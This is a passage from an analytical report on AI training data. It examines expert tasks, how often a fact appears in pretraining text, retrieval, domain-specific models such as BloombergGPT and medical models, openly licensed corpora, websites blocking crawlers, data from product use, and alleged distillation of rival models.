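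Skills that are useful in many jobs probably transfer better than knowledge specific to one. A model could learn to plan, check its work and recover from errors in one field, then do the same in another. Practice in other fields is less likely to prepare a model for the layout of a particular accounting program or the conventions of a legal document, unless the model has already seen them in pretraining.

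### When experts run out of hard problems

Expert tasks become harder to write as models catch up with the experts. The Information's *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* describes a linguistics expert who could write three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model failed. With GPT-5, released in summer 2025, he managed only one or two. If his weekly pay stayed the same, the cost of each useful task roughly doubled. This is one person's experience in one subject, and he may have used up his best ideas.

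Test results show a similar narrowing. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 failed to solve an average of about one problem in 30 on AIME 2025. OpenAI's GDPval covers more ordinary work, with over 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI created the tasks with professionals who averaged 14 years' experience, and experts choose between a model's work and a professional's. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2's work was as good as the professional's or better in about 71% of comparisons. The professional's work could therefore give the model a better example to learn from in only about 29% of them. The score doesn't measure how many tasks the model failed, since work that experts ranked lower may still be acceptable.

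Experts can make tasks harder by making them longer. A model that can answer each question in a tax return may still make a mistake somewhere in a company's full accounts. This postpones the problem, but longer tasks take more time to write and check, and the model needs more computing power for each attempt.

Another option is to rely on transfer from easier tasks, which experts can still write and solve reliably. Sun and colleagues' grader showed some such transfer in mathematics, but only on problems whose answers people already knew.

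Developers can also use checks that need no expert, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. The model can then keep learning from problems that no expert could solve, as long as it sometimes succeeds. For business strategy or medical advice, the real outcome could serve as a check, but it may take months or years to appear and depend on much besides the advice. A shortage of capable teachers is therefore likely to matter more in these fields than in programming or mathematics.

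## Whether specialised or private data is needed

Expert tasks mainly teach a model how to do a job. Developers may also want records that the public web doesn't contain, such as hospital notes, paid news archives and companies' internal documents. How much a model needs them depends on whether they would teach it skills or facts. A model can learn to read a balance sheet from public examples, because the skill carries over from one company's accounts to another's. But it can't work out how much a particular company owes its bank from other companies' accounts, so that figure has to be in its training data or in the prompt.

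Some tasks require data that is both specialised and private. *SHIELD* (2026) trained small models to find identifying details in clinical notes so that hospitals can remove them. On notes from another dataset, the best model scored 0.85 out of 1 on doctors' names and 0.79 on patients' names. It found only 39% of hospital names, compared with 87% for a model from another project. People's names appear in similar phrases everywhere, but a model may have to know that a name belongs to a hospital. Differences in how the datasets label hospitals explain part of the gap.

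### How often a fact appears

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how recall depends on the number of times a fact appears in pretraining text. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The count is rough. In a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

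BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by an average of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

Two results suggest that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. People who could look at the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Removing these documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them, but barely changed it on questions that had few, which neither version could answer well.

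Recall of rare facts improves slowly with model size. If the trend continued, a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters, about 6 million times as many as the largest one has, to match people on questions about rare facts. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, and newer models are trained on far more text. If accuracy rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in a fact's mentions, going from 300 billion to 30 trillion training tokens would add about 20 points for a fact whose mentions grew in proportion.

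More text of the same kind doesn't fill every gap in a model's knowledge, however. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large collections of text and found that facts that were rare in one tended to be rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. If a fact appears only in private records, a model can't learn it from any amount of public text.

### Fetching documents at the time of use

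Retrieval is an alternative to training on the facts. It has three steps:

1. A search program compares the user's question with a collection of documents.
2. It adds the most relevant passages to the prompt.
3. The model answers with the passages in front of it.

Kandpal and colleagues tested this with GPT-Neo models of up to 20 billion parameters. They added three Wikipedia paragraphs to each prompt, found with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives unusual words more weight. This improved accuracy at every level of rarity, and most of all for rare facts. When the researchers supplied the correct paragraph themselves, the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people do. The models could therefore use rare facts that they couldn't recall. BM25 was slightly less likely to find the right passage for rare facts,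 so retrieval only partly solved the problem.

With retrieval, a bank can use a general model on its own records without giving them to the developer for training. If the bank corrects a document, the model can use the new version immediately. But a few retrieved passages can't reveal a pattern of fraud spread across a million transactions, and documents alone don't always teach a model a skill. After training on text about the programming language Q, Agashe and colleagues' model solved none of the test problems until it was also trained on tasks with checked answers.

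### BloombergGPT

The best-known attempt to build a model around a private archive is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter finance model from the data company Bloomberg (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023). The team assembled 709 billion tokens, about half of them financial, and trained the model on 569 billion of the total.

| Part of the collection | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Financial websites | 298 | 42.0% |
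| News from other publishers | 38 | 5.3% |
| Company filings | 14 | 2.0% |
| Press releases | 9 | 1.2% |
| Bloomberg's own news and analysis | 5 | 0.7% |
| General public datasets | 345 | 48.7% |

Websites, filings and press releases make up 88% of BloombergGPT's financial training text, and most of this material is open to anyone willing to collect and clean it. The model is therefore mainly a test of specialised data and only slightly a test of private data.

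BloombergGPT did better on financial tasks than three general models of its time, GPT-NeoX, OPT-66B and BLOOM-176B. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), it was much better at judging whether financial text was positive or negative. BLOOM-176B was the best at picking out the names of companies and people, though all the models were close. When the task also required matching each company to its stock-market symbol, BloombergGPT did best by a wide margin. Recognising names is a general skill, but matching them to symbols requires facts that appear far more often in financial text than in ordinary text.

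BloombergGPT's advantage over general models didn't last. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month, March 2023. Later that year, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's results with BloombergGPT's published scores and found that GPT-4 was better at judging financial sentiment and answering questions about company reports. The comparison shows that a developer could gain more from a stronger general model than from devoting half of a smaller model's training to finance. It doesn't show that financial data was useless, because GPT-4 came from a much larger training effort. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the archive and one without it.

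Financial facts also go out of date. *FinGPT* (2023) makes this criticism of BloombergGPT and notes that retraining is expensive. BloombergGPT's newest financial documents were from July 2022, so it needed retrieval to answer any question about later prices or earnings, just as a general model would.

### Medicine

Early results in medicine seemed to conflict. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared 12 models on three tasks that used hospital records. Smaller models pretrained on clinical notes matched or beat much larger general ones. That same year, Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4, a general model, on MedQA, which has questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They put similar solved questions in the prompt, had the model reason in writing, and chose the most common of several answers. GPT-4 scored 90.2%, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which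 Google had tuned for medicine.

The difference between the tests can explain both results. Licensing exams cover published medicine, which general models learn from textbooks and articles. Hospital notes are private, and doctors write them in a compressed style with local abbreviations. General models' training data contains little such writing, so training on real notes gave the specialised models an advantage.

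Newer general models have narrowed the gap, though the evidence is mixed. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compared general and specialist models that accept images as well as text. After some fine-tuning on medical examples, the general models often matched or beat the specialist ones on the specialists' own kind of task. The comparison favours the general models, because the specialist models received no such fine-tuning. The general models still needed labelled medical data, so the result is stronger evidence against building a medical model from scratch than against collecting medical data. The researchers did not measure how many labelled examples a general model needs to catch up.

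*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) argues that a general model should coordinate the work and reason about the case, while specialist models interpret scans and physiological signals such as heart traces. This split fits the distinction between published and private material, since the web has far fewer expert-labelled scans than descriptions of diseases.

Exam scores don't establish whether medical or general models work better in a hospital. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is no conclusive evidence from daily practice that medical models consistently outperform general ones. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a study in which general models beat specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks, and a response arguing that the benchmarks were too limited to support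 a general conclusion.

### Models trained on openly licensed text

Another way to test how much restricted data matters is to train a model without it. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 7.6 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or has a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The 30 sources include research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, computer code and transcripts of a million YouTube videos. At four bytes per token, this is about 1.9 trillion tokens before filtering, or roughly 2% of the usable public text.

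Licence notices alone don't reliably identify such text, because people sometimes republish a copyrighted work under an open licence they have no right to grant, and a notice on a web page may apply only to one photograph. The researchers therefore checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand and left out several popular sources. They also excluded text written by language models, because it is legally unclear whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can carry an open licence.

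The two Comma models each have 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The first beat models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text on more than half of the tests, and did especially well on knowledge and programming. The second was competitive with Llama 2 7B, although its training data repeated some sources up to 16 times.

Comma fell short on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues point out that HellaSwag results depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, all of which are rare in their collection. People seldom attach an open licence to such writing. Openly licensed text can therefore supply a great deal of formal knowledge but much less knowledge of everyday life.

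The gap is larger between Comma and newer models. Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests. Since Comma was competitive with models trained on equal amounts of text, the quantity of its training data is probably a greater handicap than the quality, although Qwen3 also benefited from newer training methods.

Later work has tried to get more from a small amount of open text. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) presents TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile. The paper reports that TinyComma did better in its tests than other open models of its size, but worse than the 7-billion-parameter Comma models.

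Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, assembled a collection of 211 billion tokens that combines open or legally low-risk text with a large amount of model-written material, including worked problems in mathematics and code. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different collections, for 300 billion tokens each. Their collection gave better average results than Comma's, the other openly licensed ones, and FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of filtered web pages. It came close to DCLM, another strong web collection, but remained behind Nemotron-CC-HQ, which is more heavily processed.

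These results depend on a looser definition of open data. Nguyen and colleagues required the models that generated the synthetic text to have permissive licences, but those models may have been trained on unlicensed web pages, so some of the content of the synthetic text could come indirectly from restricted data. Their collection also includes GSM8K's training questions, which makes its strength in school mathematics less surprising.

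Other collections are larger or cover other languages. *The German Commons* (2025) provides 154 billion tokens of German text. Common Corpus has 2 trillion tokens in many languages, though *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a concern that some of its licence labels are wrong. None is close in size to the collections used to train leading commercial models.

### Websites that close to crawlers

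Many website owners now refuse to let AI developers collect their pages. They usually do this in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers (programs that download web pages) may visit which parts of a site, though compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) reports that in less than a year, such files closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web collection, and other major collections. Websites' terms of service restricted the use of nearly 45%.

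The losses are modest in volume. If compute grows fivefold a year, the public stock would run out little more than a month sooner with 8% of it lost, and about nine months sooner with 45% lost. The composition of the remaining text may matter more. *Consent in Crisis* warns that restrictions shift training data away from news and forums and towards older pages.

Old copies also remain in circulation. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined websites in a dataset built from the Common Crawl archive and found rules about Common Crawl's crawler in 353,000 robots.txt files. The researchers suspect that many owners added these rules after the archive had copied their pages. *Apertus* (2025), the predecessor of Apertus 1.5, applied such refusals retroactively by removing older text from sites that now block AI crawlers. This removed more text in English than in other languages.

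Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how obeying robots.txt affects a model's performance. Removing blocked sites cut FineWeb-Edu by 8%. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of the full dataset and another on the same amount of the reduced one. The first averaged 42.5% on ten general tests and the second 42.8%. The second model's lead comes from a single test on which it scored 5.3 points higher, and without that test it would be 0.3 points behind. When they also removed 1,158 news sites, the average was 42.6%.

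One reason is that other websites repeat what publishers write. Fan and colleagues found long passages matching *New York Times* articles in 0.35% of documents in the full collection, and still in 0.27% after removing blocked sites. Another reason may be that small models have little specialised knowledge to lose. Both models scored 32.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

A difference did appear in medicine. The researchers took a model trained for 1.6 trillion tokens on permitted text only, and added some of the blocked text in a final stage of 100 billion tokens. The table shows the scores after that stage.

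| Blocked text added | Biomedical research (PubMedQA) | Health and science facts | News (Reuters-QA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 | 65.1 |
| News | 61.2 | 44.7 | 64.6 |
| Medicine | 63.0 | 46.9 | 65.1 |
| Mathematics and science | 61.6 | 45.6 | 65.3 |

Training on medical text raised the two medical scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points, while training on news text did not improve scores on questions about the news. The medical gains are small, but after a shorter run of 100 billion tokens in total, the only medical gain was 0.6 points, on health and science facts. Restricted sources may therefore matter more as training uses up the open web's text on a subject. Experiments with larger models would be needed to confirm this.

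Some developers pay for access instead. In 2024, Reuters reported that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. These payments show that the buyers value the content, but not that their models would be worse without training on it. The News Corp agreement also lets OpenAI retrieve current articles and display them in answers. A licence also reduces the risk of a lawsuit.

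### Data from product use

Companies whose products use AI models collect data that nobody else can buy. For example, the maker of a coding tool collects programmers' decisions to accept or reject its suggested edits. These decisions come from people who know what the program should do, and they concern real tasks rather than ones invented by contractors.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, described in September 2025 how it trains the model that suggests edits as people type. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor used reinforcement learning with programmers' decisions as the reward. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

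0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that their acceptance rate was 28% higher, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones.

A rival would struggle to reproduce this data, because the decisions are about one particular model's suggestions in one particular editor. After each update, Cursor collected new decisions within about two hours, since reactions to an older model's suggestions are less useful for training the next one. A company without users can't collect data this way, however much it spends.

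It is less clear how much such data matters for general ability. Cursor's figures come from the company itself and measure how well the model fits its product. Programmers may also accept code that contains a hidden mistake, so acceptance is an imperfect check. Training on bought coding tasks might have taught the model to write equally good code, though probably not when to refrain from suggesting any.

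### Copying from rivals' models

A developer who lacks private data can try to get its benefits by training on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation. Most leading companies forbid this in their terms of use.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* adds that requests from accounts allegedly linked to DeepSeek included grading answers against rubrics, and that these grades could serve as rewards for RL. When Anthropic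 released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

OpenAI had made similar claims about DeepSeek earlier that month in a memo to a US congressional committee. Liu (2026) reported in CNN's *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI. The article contains no reply to Anthropic from any of the three companies.

US officials later accused Moonshot of copying American models to build its Kimi K3. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations. In September, several US agencies issued a joint warning about distillation. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to *China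 dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

Both sides have interests in the outcome. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China, while the Chinese government wants to prevent sanctions. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's evidence, which includes network addresses, account records and reports from unnamed partners. Even if Anthropic's description of the traffic is accurate, it doesn't show how much the exchanges improved the models.

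OpenThoughts3 contains 1.2 million worked solutions, but s1 improved greatly with only 1,000, so even 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could teach a capable base model a good deal. Rivals can pick up some of the skill that a company gained from its users, as they can with bought expert tasks, so the advantage from private training data may be short-lived. Private facts are better protected, because a rival can't extract a hospital's records from a model that never trained on them.
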